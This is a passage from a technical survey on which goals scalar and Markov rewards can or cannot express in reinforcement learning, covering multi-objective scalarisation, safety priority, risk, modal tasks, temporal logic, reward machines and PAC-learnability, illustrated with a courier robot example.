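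A designer can respond to Aumann's objection in practice. If the courier's owner has merely not decided between delivery and charging, the designer can ask the owner to decide, or choose any reward consistent with the preferences the owner does have. Neither option resolves Chang's objection, because if two values are truly incomparable, asking won't produce the missing preference, and any single reward will add one that the owner doesn't hold.

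*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues from biology that organisms in different niches can't be ranked on one scale, and that their ultimate goal of persisting is a matter of doing well enough, which no scalar reward can represent. Neither step seems convincing. A grasshopper's own preferences could be complete even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass. And a standard of "good enough" gives a complete ranking, with every acceptable outcome tied at the top and every other outcome tied below.

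### Irrational behaviour and rational goals

Psychologists, among them Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many ways in which people's choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that these violations don't show that human goals can't be expressed as rewards, because a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Somebody who wants to save money but keeps buying things on impulse may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly.

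This is a good defence against evidence of mistakes, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If inconsistent choices never count against the axioms, then consistent choices are poor evidence for them, and the axioms have to be justified by what people would want after careful thought. Chang's objection applies there too, because a judge may think as carefully as possible and still find justice and mercy incomparable.

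Some apparent irrationality may even come from assuming completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers who collect human preferences to train AI systems usually make people choose between two options, and that a forced choice between incomparable options can make a fully rational person look less than rational. For example, a judge who can't rank mercy against justice might choose mercy one day and justice the next, and the two choices would look contradictory. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) therefore lets people answer that two options are incomparable, separately from calling them equally good, and learns a reward with several components from the answers.

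### The claim that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a more ambitious claim than the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. An agent would then acquire perception, language and planning by pursuing a single objective, without needing a separate one for each. Course slides from McGill University present the paper as a thought experiment about whether one problem could cover all of these abilities. Their examples are an animal that minimises hunger, a Go player that maximises wins and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness.

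David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the paper's four authors, restated the case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience, whereas earlier systems learned mostly from human data. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes their argument that even one reward signal, optimised very effectively, "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence". They reason that a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. For example, a robot that keeps a kitchen clean has to recognise dirt, handle fragile things and cope with the people who cook there.

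Silver and Sutton now both run companies built around this kind of learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence Adds Six "Cofounders"* that Silver's company is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton left another firm to build an AI that learns in real time, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

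*Reward is enough* doesn't answer the objection from incomparable values, and doesn't need to, because it argues that maximising reward can produce intelligence, not that reward can express every goal. A reward for cleanliness might produce a very capable robot even if no reward could express everything its owner cares about. Maximising reward might also be a hopeless way to build intelligence, even if every goal had a perfect reward. Evidence that reward produces capable agents therefore supports the paper's claim without showing that all goals satisfy the five axioms.

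Choosing the right reward also matters more as agents become more capable, because a capable agent will pursue a wrong reward more effectively. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, disputes that they know how to make such agents do what people want.

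## Several objectives, risk, and keeping options open

*Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, also claims that a scalar reward, a single number per step, can represent weighted combinations of objectives and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". It treats methods built for several objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue, mostly qualitatively, that agents with several separate rewards can capture aspects of intelligence that a single reward cannot. Skalse and Abate proved three theorems that make the question of expressiveness precise. The theorems cover goals with several objectives, attitudes to risk, and demands about what an agent could do.

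### Several objectives and one reward

Suppose the courier robot serves two offices, with a separate reward for each. Every policy then has two scores, its expected returns under the two rewards, and the designer needs a rule that turns pairs of scores into a ranking of policies. To scalarise the problem is to find a single Markov reward that produces the same ranking. Skalse and Abate's first theorem is that if any such reward exists, then a weighted sum of the original rewards,

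w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ,

also works. Any rule that no weighted sum can reproduce is therefore out of reach.

This is because every return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that reflect how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the designer's ranking depends only on the scores, two policies with the same scores must have the same return under the new reward. The new return is then linear in the weights and changes only when the scores do, so it must be a linear function of the scores.

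For example, suppose three policies score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) on two objectives. A designer who wants to maximise the worst score picks the third. Under any weights w₁ and w₂, the third policy earns 2w₁ + 2w₂, which is halfway between the 4w₁ and 4w₂ that the other two earn. Equal weights make all three tie, and unequal weights make one of the first two best.

If the third policy scored (3, 3), equal weights would rank it first, with a total of 6 against 4 for each lopsided policy. But equal weights would still get other comparisons wrong. A policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose which lopsided policy to follow averages (2, 2). Judged by the worse score on either objective, it beats both lopsided policies, but equal weights rank all three the same.

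Memory can't fix this failure, although it fixed the one with the two buttons. The rule ranks the coin toss above both of the options it chooses between, even though it ranks those options equally. This violates the independence axiom, so even a reward that depends on the whole history can't reproduce the rule. The designer may not want this rule anyway, since each run of the coin toss leaves one office with nothing. A designer who wants both offices served in every run could maximise the average, across runs, of the lower of the two offices' totals. The coin toss scores 0 on that measure, and a reward can express the measure if the state records both totals.

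The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. If a group's expected utility depends only on the expected utilities of its members, it must be a weighted sum of theirs. Skalse and Abate apply their version to four common rules:

| Rule | When one Markov reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Maximise the lowest score | The same objective has the lowest score under every policy |
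| Strict priority: compare the first scores, and use the second only to break ties | The other objectives rank policies in the same order as the first, in exactly the reverse order, or all equal |
| Count how many scores reach their thresholds | For each threshold, every policy reaches it or none does |
| Maximise one score, provided another reaches a threshold | Every policy reaches it, none does, or both rewards rank policies identically |

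In each case, a reward works only when the rule has lost its point.

### Strict priority

Designers often want safety to take strict priority over speed. In a known environment, a large penalty for harm can ensure that the best policy follows this priority. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them, and a large enough penalty makes that difference outweigh any gain in speed. But randomized policies can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite penalty ranks all policies correctly.

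*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds strict priority into the reward. It drops the continuity axiom and keeps completeness, transitivity and independence. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that utilities then become lists of numbers compared in order, with later numbers used only to break ties.

Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list, so Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First. It posits an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Two numbers are then enough: the probability p of staying safe, and a return v that counts only safe runs. If a safe step with reward r and discount γ comes before such a future, the pair becomes

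(p, p·r + γv).

The step's reward is multiplied by p because a run that ends in disaster forfeits everything it earned earlier.

They compare strict priority with a penalty and a constraint, using a path past an unsafe region. The courier could face a similar choice:

| Route | Chance of injuring someone | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the crowd | 2% | 2 |
| Along the wall | 1% | 3 |
| Around the building | 0 | 10 |

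If avoiding injury has strict priority, the robot goes around the building. If the chance of injury must be at most 1 per cent, it goes along the wall. A penalty for injury can lead to any of the three routes, depending on its size. If an injury counts as 50 minutes, the route through the crowd is best, with a total of 3 minutes. At 200 minutes the route along the wall is best, and at 1,000 the route around the building is best.

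Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every state, as with an ordinary reward. The proof requires every discount to be below 1, so it doesn't directly cover the Safety First reward, which leaves the probability of safety undiscounted.

Strict priority can also be too strict. If even the longest route carried a tiny risk, an agent that put safety strictly first would stay at the Dock forever. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that these goals suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

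### Constraints on averages

A constrained problem asks the agent to maximise one expected return while keeping another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that such a goal can violate both independence and continuity. An agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four possible histories. Suppose the first reward counts parcels delivered, the second measures the change in battery charge, and the average change must not be negative. These payoffs illustrate the argument:

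| History | Parcels | Change in charge |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| LR | 4 | 0 |
| RL | 2 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A coin toss between RL and RR is better than LL, because it averages 1 parcel and gains charge, while LL breaks the constraint. Mixing each option equally with RR reverses this preference. The coin toss mixed with RR averages half a parcel, while LL mixed with RR averages 5 parcels with no change in charge, which the constraint allows. This violates independence, under which mixing both options equally with the same alternative cannot reverse a preference.

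These preferences violate continuity. LR is better than RR, and RR is better than LL because LL breaks the constraint, so continuity requires some mixture of LR and LL to be exactly as good as RR. No such mixture exists, because any chance of LL takes the average charge below zero and makes the mixture worse than RR, while LR alone is better than RR.

The best policy here is a coin toss between LL and RR, which delivers 5 parcels on average, while the best single history within the constraint delivers 4. With an ordinary reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so randomness is never necessary. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this difference to the independence axiom, which strict priority satisfies but constrained problems violate.

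Whether the violation is a fault depends on what the average represents. If a fleet of robots shares one store of energy, it makes sense for one robot's surplus to offset another's deficit. But a single robot's surplus on Tuesday doesn't help if its battery was flat on Monday, so the designer probably wants a limit on every run.

### Risk

Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model such caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

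If this choice ends the run, a designer can replace the rewards of 5 and 11 with their square roots. This stops working when rewards accumulate. Suppose the agent has already earned 100. Taking the certain 5 gives √105, or about 10.25, while the gamble gives the average of √111 and √100, or about 10.27, so the agent should now gamble. The right choice depends on the total so far, which a Markov reward can't reflect.

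Skalse and Abate's second theorem makes this general. Suppose γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order. Then their returns G₁ and G₂ differ only in scale and starting point:

G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b above 0.

The square root of a return does not have this form, and neither do the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic utilities that economists use to model risk aversion. So no Markov reward can produce a return that equals one of these functions on every trajectory.

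The proof considers trajectories that use only two transitions. With γ at 0.5, the steps have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Every number between 0 and 2 has a binary expansion, so choosing when to use the first transition can give it any share of the total weight, from none to all. This produces enough exact ties to determine the relative sizes of all the rewards.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a lower limit on γ, but a small example shows that it does. Let γ be 0.1, and let three transitions have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under one reward function and 0, 1 and 3 under another. Later steps count for so little that both functions rank any two trajectories by the first step at which the trajectories' rewards differ. The rankings are identical, but the returns differ by more than scale and starting point. This matters little in practice, because designers usually set γ at 0.9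 or higher.

A more important limitation is that the theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, while most environments allow only some. For example, a hand-made reward works for the single choice between 5 and the gamble. Skalse and Abate reply that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward may encourage different behaviour in other environments.

Bowling and colleagues consider another form of caution, a penalty on the variance of the return. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean return of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a return of 1 every time. This second policy, which requires remembering the first reward, is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance.

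Bowling and colleagues say that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem. This is true for the best policy, but not for the whole ranking. If the penalty is exactly twice the variance, a certain 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 are both worth 1. Independence requires an equal mixture of the two to be worth 1 as well, but the mixture has a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so it is worth only 0.875. The variance penalty therefore violates independence, and adding more memory cannot fix this.

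### Enough, and no more

Rewarding an agent for each apple doesn't express the goal of collecting exactly three, because the agent will go on to collect a fourth. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding a running total, called the stock, to the state. Without discounting, the stock c is a starting amount plus all rewards so far. With a discount factor γ, it becomes (c + r)/γ after each reward r, which keeps past and future rewards on the same scale.

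The designer then chooses a function f of the final stock and asks the agent to maximise its expected value. Without discounting, the corresponding reward for a step is

f(new stock) − f(old stock).

For three apples, start the stock at −3 and let f(c) = −|c|. Each of the first three apples brings the stock closer to 0 and earns 1. Each later apple takes it further away and costs 1. The same trained agent will collect two apples if its stock starts at −2. Other functions express other goals, where c is the total minus the target:

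| Goal | f(c) |
|---|---|
| As much as possible | c |
| As close to the target as possible | −\|c\| |
| At least the target | c if c is negative, otherwise 0 |
| At most the target | −c if c is positive, otherwise 0 |

The sum of the last two functions, each with its own target, expresses the goal of staying within a range. Ávila Pires and colleagues apply the same idea to models of hunger. An animal that wants to be as close as possible to an ideal level would try to become hungrier after overeating, while one that only wants to remove a deficit would not.

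The square root fits the same scheme, so an agent that knows its total can be risk-averse. The claim by Silver and colleagues about risk is therefore true for utilities of this kind if the state includes that total, and false otherwise. Discounting adds two conditions. Multiplying all totals by γ must not change which policy is better, and in runs without a fixed limit on their length, f must not become arbitrarily steep. The square root meets the first but not the second, because it is arbitrarily steep near 0.

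"At least the target" is one version of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting something good enough. But an agent that maximises this function may still go to great lengths to raise its chance of reaching the target from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

An aspiration-based agent tries to keep its expected total within a given range instead of maximising it. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve. Suppose the target is 6, one action allows anything from 0 to 4, and another allows 8 to 10. The agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, then aims for 4 after the first action or 8 after the second, which averages 6. When it sees the next state, it rescales its target to the same relative position within the new range. With several measures, such as apples bought and money spent, the ranges become regions.

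No reward can single out the policies that satisfy an aspiration such as "an expected total between 5 and 7". Suppose one policy averages 2 and another averages 10. Both fail, but choosing between them by coin toss averages 6, which is acceptable. Under any reward, the coin toss has an expected reward exactly halfway between those of the two policies, so it can't score higher than both. This problem doesn't arise when the range applies to each run's total, because the coin toss would then nearly always miss the range if each policy's total stays close to its average.

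### Keeping options open

Suppose the courier's owner says, "You should always be able to return to the Dock." The robot must avoid places from which it couldn't return, but it doesn't have to go back. Skalse and Abate call this a modal task, one that depends on what the agent could do and not only on what it does. They represent it by a reward that depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. For instance, the robot might receive a reward of -1 whenever it enters a state from which it can't reach the Dock.

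Their third theorem is that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in any one known environment, but no single reward can express the same task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Suppose the Office door swings both ways in one building and locks behind the robot in another. The reward must penalise entering the Office in the second building, but the same penalty would discourage a harmless delivery in the first.

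The proof is short, because in a known environment one can calculate the modal reward for every state and use the results as an ordinary reward. The practical argument matters more. To write that reward, the designer has to find every state from which the robot can return, and designers use reinforcement learning partly to avoid analysing the environment in such detail. If the state recorded the type of door, one reward could cover both buildings, but the designer would still have to work out what each door makes possible.

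Modal instructions may also be more robust than ordinary ones. Skalse and Abate compare telling an agent to avoid unsafe states with telling it to avoid any state from which it could soon reach an unsafe one. A robot that learned to follow the first instruction in a simulator might walk along the edge of a staircase, where a small error in the simulation could make it fall. The second instruction keeps it away from the edge.

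Work on avoiding side effects uses the same idea. A courier rewarded only for delivery has no reason to walk around a vase, and a designer can't list every object it should leave intact. But breaking the vase permanently rules out every future in which it is whole. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues therefore penalised agents for making states harder to reach, and later for reducing their ability to complete possible future tasks. Such a penalty protects the vase even if the designer never thought of it. It can also discourage useful changes that nobody wants to reverse, so the designer still has to weigh it against the main task.

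### Learning these goals directly

A goal that no Markov reward expresses may still be learnable, because an algorithm can use more information than one reward per step. Researchers have built algorithms for strict priority, constraints, several forms of risk aversion and some modal tasks. Skalse and Abate sketch two more general methods, which they did not implement.

The first applies to any smooth function U of the scores J₁ to Jₖ. Many learning algorithms improve a policy by making small changes to its parameters in the direction that raises its return fastest. For U, that direction is

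(∂U/∂J₁)∇J₁ + … + (∂U/∂Jₖ)∇Jₖ,

where ∇Jᵢ is the direction that raises score i fastest. Each update uses a linear weighting of the objectives, but the weights change as the scores change. If U is a smooth approximation of the worst score, nearly all the weight goes to whichever objective is clearly behind. The algorithm can therefore pursue a balance that no fixed weighting would favour.

In the second method, which is for modal tasks, the agent learns its main task and also how well it could perform certain side tasks. For the courier, one side task is to reach the Dock, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount factor close to 1. The optimal value V of this side task is 0 wherever return is impossible. The designer multiplies the main reward by tanh(V), which is 0 when V is 0 and approaches 1 as V grows, so the courier gets no reward for entering a room it can't leave.

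To make an agent avoid states that are a few steps from danger, the designer defines a side task of reaching an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and subtracts its value from the main reward. The penalty is 1 if the agent could enter an unsafe state on its next step, and 0.24 if that would take five steps. The agent can learn the side task's value without ever carrying it out, because the Q* update works with actions chosen for another purpose. But the estimates of that value depend on where the agent has been, and Skalse and Abate warn that an agent focused on its main task may explore too little to learn what it could do.

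Ávila Pires and colleagues extend dynamic programming by storing, for each state and stock, the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, and choosing the action with the best distribution. In runs of limited length without discounting, their method can optimize for the goal that no run may end with a negative total. Under this goal, a policy that fails once in a thousand runs is no better than one that always fails. This violates independence, so no reward can express the goal, even if the state includes the stock.

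They also built a neural-network version for goals that are expected values of a function of the total. They trained a single agent to reach a range of target scores in the Atari game Pong, using the starting stock to specify the target.

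## Goals about the order of events: temporal logic and reward machines

"Fetch the parcel, deliver it and return to the Dock" is a goal about the order of events. A target state describes only how a run should end, and a Markov reward cannot depend on what the courier has already done unless the state records it. Linear temporal logic can express the whole goal in one line, and a reward machine can turn it into rewards for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But for many temporal goals, no fixed amount of experience guarantees a good policy.

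### Four temporal operators

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to specify how computer systems should behave. An LTL formula is true or false of an entire infinite run. It combines simple facts about each state, such as "the robot is in the Hall", using "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators:

| Operator | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step |
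| G p ("always") | p is true at this step and at every later one |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true at this step or at some later one |
| p U q ("until") | q is true at this step or at some later one, and p is true at every step before that |

Two of these operators are enough to define the others. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) starts with "next" and "until", then defines "eventually p" as "true until p" and "always p" as "not eventually not p".

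If "delivered" means that the parcel is on the Office floor, three instructions for the courier are:

| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Eventually deliver | F delivered |
| Never enter the Hall while the door is locked | G ((locked and not hall) → X not hall) |
| Deliver, then return | F (delivered and F dock) |

To write the formula, the designer has to settle details such as whether the robot may remain in the Hall if the door locks while it is inside. The second formula allows this, but the simpler formula G not (hall and locked) would count it as a failure.

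Operators can also be nested. G F dock means that the robot keeps returning to the Dock forever, and F G dock means that it eventually stays there forever. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates standard control tasks in the same way. Balancing a pole is G up, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright is F G up. In reinforcement learning, the value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, so every formula ranks all policies.

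Planners need temporal logic formulas because many goals have no final state, or restrict how a plan may reach one. *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents* (Zhao, 2010) gives the example of a robot that must get to a room without hitting the wall on the way. If every action has only one possible outcome, a plan produces a single sequence of states, and a program can check whether that sequence satisfies the formula.

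### A reward machine for fetching, delivering and returning

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward machine as a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for changing state, and a rule that sets the reward for each step according to the machine state. To keep the courier's machine small, we assume the robot can put the parcel down only in the Office.

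| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fetched | The robot picks up the parcel | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | The robot puts the parcel down in the Office | Delivered | 0 |
| Delivered | The robot arrives at the Dock | Finished | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine state unchanged and earns nothing. Moving from the Hall to the Dock earns 1 after a delivery and 0 before it, so the learner must add the machine state to its own state, like the last button pressed in the two-button task. With γ at 0.9, the optimal values of these combined states are:

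| Room | Not fetched | Carrying | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.59 | 0.66 | (finished) |
| Hall | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Office | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The Hall now has three values, and the best action there changes as the task proceeds. The robot should go left to fetch the parcel, right while carrying it, and left again after delivering it. The Bellman equation holds for the combined states, so value iteration and Q* updates work as usual.

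The learner doesn't need to know any transition probabilities to do this, because after each step it observes the new room and looks up the new machine state. Alur and colleagues show that every policy has the same value in the combined problem as in the original one.

A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't compare two counts that may grow without limit. Suppose the courier must bring back exactly as many empty boxes as it has delivered parcels, and the machine has ten states. There are eleven possible counts from 0 to 10 deliveries, so at least two of them, say 3 and 7, must lead to the same state. The machine then gives the same reward for bringing back three boxes in both cases, although this is right only after three deliveries. Adding states only moves the problem to larger numbers. LTL has the same limit, because a finite automaton can check any LTL formula.

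### Turning formulas into rewards

Researchers usually train an agent on an LTL formula by translating the formula into an automaton, combining the automaton's states with the environment's, and rewarding the agent when the automaton reaches an accepting state. The combined states let the agent keep track of which relevant events have happened, but the rule for adding up rewards can still give it a different goal from the one the formula expresses.

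Suppose the courier must eventually deliver and can take two routes. The long route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The short route takes 4 steps, but half the time the robot falls down a shaft and never delivers. Under the formula "eventually deliver", the long route is better because it succeeds with probability 1, against ½ for the short one. With a reward of 1 for delivery and γ at 0.9, the short route is better, at 0.36 against 0.14. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the long route better, at 0.83 against 0.49, but a long enough safe route would still be worth less than the short one.

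Alur and colleagues prove that for some sets of states and actions, no discounted reward makes the right policies optimal under all possible transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. In any one environment, a high enough discount factor works, but how high it must be depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

Averaging the rewards over the whole run, instead of discounting them, works for "eventually" and "always". For example, the machine can give 1 for every step after delivery, so the long-run average is 1 if the robot ever delivers and 0 if it never does. This doesn't extend easily to "return to the Dock again and again for ever". A robot that returns once every million steps satisfies that formula, but its average reward is almost the same as that of a robot that never returns. A policy with a 99 per cent chance of staying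 at the Dock all the time would therefore get a higher average reward than one that is certain to keep returning but does so rarely.

Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine tracking only the facts in the formula avoids this in every environment. They leave open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Le and colleagues did translate LTL into average rewards in 2024.

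### How a tiny risk reverses the best policy

Suppose the courier must always stay upright. It can patrol a corridor forever, or go down a ramp to a storeroom where it cannot fall, but it falls on the ramp one time in ten. If the corridor is perfectly safe, patrolling is best because it succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for the storeroom. If each step in the corridor carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall, a courier that patrols forever will eventually fall with probability 1, so the storeroom is best.

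The robot can hardly tell these two corridors apart from experience. Even in the dangerous one, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no fall in a million steps. Alur and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities makes a policy that had no chance of success optimal.

Discounted rewards don't have this problem. If the penalty for a fall is 1 and γ is 0.9, the expected penalty is about 0.00000001 for the dangerous corridor and about 0.1 for the ramp, so patrolling is best in both cases. A small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small loss. But discounting also makes the agent nearly ignore disasters in the distant future.

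### Which temporal goals are learnable

A common guarantee for learning algorithms is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. This means that after a number of steps that one can calculate in advance, the learner probably has a policy close to the best one. The number may depend on the size of the problem and on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for goals of the form "always p".

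Yang and colleagues, working at the same time, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it is true. "Deliver within 20 steps" meets this condition. "Eventually deliver" doesn't, because a delivery may still come after any number of steps without one, and neither does "always stay upright", because a robot that hasn't fallen yet may still fall.

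The proof uses pairs of environments that a learner can't tell apart. For example, the Office might be locked and the Hall might have two levers. One lever opens the door and the other jams it permanently, but each pull has only a small probability p of doing anything. Pulling the right lever repeatedly gets the robot in with probability 1, and pulling the wrong one never does. Until a pull has an effect, the robot can only guess which lever is which.

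After N pulls, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is then wrong half the time. To keep the probability of a bad policy down to δ, the robot needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

Reaching 90 per cent confidence takes about 1,600 pulls if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed number of pulls is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues then show how to build a similar pair of environments for any formula whose truth can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

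They also tested existing algorithms on this kind of problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as p fell. The algorithms eventually learned the task, but someone who doesn't know p can't tell how much training is enough.

### Ways to restore a guarantee

Adding a deadline makes a goal learnable but also changes the goal. With a 20-step deadline, a delivery on step 21 counts as a failure. Deadlines are also clumsy to write in plain LTL. Yang and colleagues point out that "p holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms, and that some specialised languages can state such goals more briefly.

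A designer can also discount the formula itself, for example by giving a delivery on step k a score of γᵏ⁻¹ instead of 1. This is the courier's ordinary delivery reward, so the existing PAC algorithms apply. If each lever works only one time in a million and γ is 0.9, even the right lever has an expected score of at most about 0.00001, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the score. Yang and colleagues conjectured that relaxed versions of LTL are PAC-learnable more generally, by analogy with discounted rewards.

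Designers can keep the original formula if they know something about the environment. For instance, PAC algorithms exist for "eventually reach" if the smallest nonzero transition probability is known. Palasamudram and colleagues turn this into a method for learners that don't know it. Their algorithm works in stages, and at stage k it does the following:

1. Assume that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ.
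2. Simulate the environment often enough that, if the assumption is true, the resulting policy is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
3. Output that policy and go on to the next stage.

Suppose the smallest probability is really one in a thousand, and the best policy's chance of success is 0.01 higher than the next best deterministic policy's. The assumption is true from stage 10, since 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1,024. The permitted error is by then below 0.01, so any policy within it must be optimal. The probabilities of failure from stage 10 onwards add up to 1/512, so there is at least a 99.8 per cent chance that every policy from then on is optimal. In any environment, the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes, with probability 1.

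This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the learner never detects that it has made its last mistake. It is still stronger than earlier results. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues (2025), which limits the learner's regret, may keep producing suboptimal policies forever. In experiments by Palasamudram and colleagues on standard benchmarks, optimal policies appeared quickly.

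The method also extends to the rest of LTL. The planner first finds the combined states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, which requires knowing only which transitions are possible. It then maximises the probability of reaching one of those states.

### Goals that compare policies

An LTL formula describes a single run, but a policy can lead to many runs when actions have uncertain effects. Reinforcement learning handles this with probabilities. Many planning models list the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. With such a model, a designer who can't demand success on every run may want the agent to try its best.

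An older logic, CTL\*, adds the phrases "on every path" and "on some path". These refer to all paths in the environment, including those the agent's policy rules out. Zhao proves that CTL\* therefore cannot express some goals, and extends it with "on every path that the policy allows" and "on some path that the policy allows". The extended logic, π-CTL\*, still cannot express one natural version of trying one's best.

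Suppose the courier robot is in the Hall with the instruction "Make sure of getting into the Office if you can; otherwise, always keep a chance of getting in." In an old building, its only way into the Office is to push a sticking door, which may not open. In a new building, it can push the same kind of door or use a key card that always works. Pushing the door is acceptable only in the old building.

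The possible paths are the same in both buildings, since at each step the robot either stays in the Hall or gets into the Office. The policy of pushing also allows the same paths in both. A formula that refers only to paths must therefore accept pushing in both buildings or in neither.

Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-Determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, solve this with P-CTL\*, which adds the quantifiers "there is a policy" and "for every policy". The courier's instruction then becomes a condition on every state the courier's policy can lead to. If some policy guarantees entry from that state, the courier's policy must do so too. Otherwise, it must always leave entry possible.

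Zhao applies P-CTL\* to an example with five policies that make different efforts to reach a target. Requiring success on every path rejects all five, and requiring it on some path accepts four. A formula that combines three conditions of the form "if some policy can do this, yours must" accepts only the best one. P-CTL\* can also express "go to the Office, and until you get there, always have some policy that guarantees reaching a charger". This is a modal task, like those Skalse and Abate express with rewards that depend on the transition probabilities.

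The key card example works only because it leaves out probabilities. If each push has a one in ten chance of opening the sticking door, a robot that keeps pushing gets in with probability 1, so "eventually be in the Office" ranks pushing and using the key card equally. A designer who still prefers the key card probably cares about the delay, which a discounted reward can express.

### A comparison of 17 goal languages

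In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 goal languages, including Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL. They count one language as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They settle all 289 ordered pairs and summarize the results in a diagram. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current state, possibly at random, though they say that many of the results carry over to policies with memory.

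A direct ranking of all policies is at the top of the diagram and can, by definition, express any ordering of policies. A method lower down uses any function to score each complete trajectory, then averages the scores. This method includes Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL, which score trajectories in more specific ways.

Some very different languages are equally expressive. A single Markov reward followed by an arbitrary function of its return can express everything that a score for each trajectory can. The designer chooses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, and the function maps each return to the score of its trajectory. A function of several expected returns can also take account of everything about the trajectories that a policy produces, but it may need one reward function for each combination of state, action and next state. With ten states and four actions,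 the courier would need 400 reward functions.

Many other pairs of languages differ in what they can express:

| Can express the goal | Cannot express it | Type of goal |
|---|---|---|
| LTL, average reward | Markov reward, reward machines | Some rankings in which a tiny change to a policy makes its value jump |
| Markov reward, average reward | LTL | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies when all effects are certain |
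| Markov reward, LTL | Average reward | A preference about the first few steps only |
| A function of one expected return | A score for each trajectory | "Succeed at least half the time", with no credit for doing better |
| A number for each policy | A ranking based on several expected returns | A preference about what a policy would do in states it never visits |
| A ranking based on several expected returns | A number for each policy | Some strict priorities |

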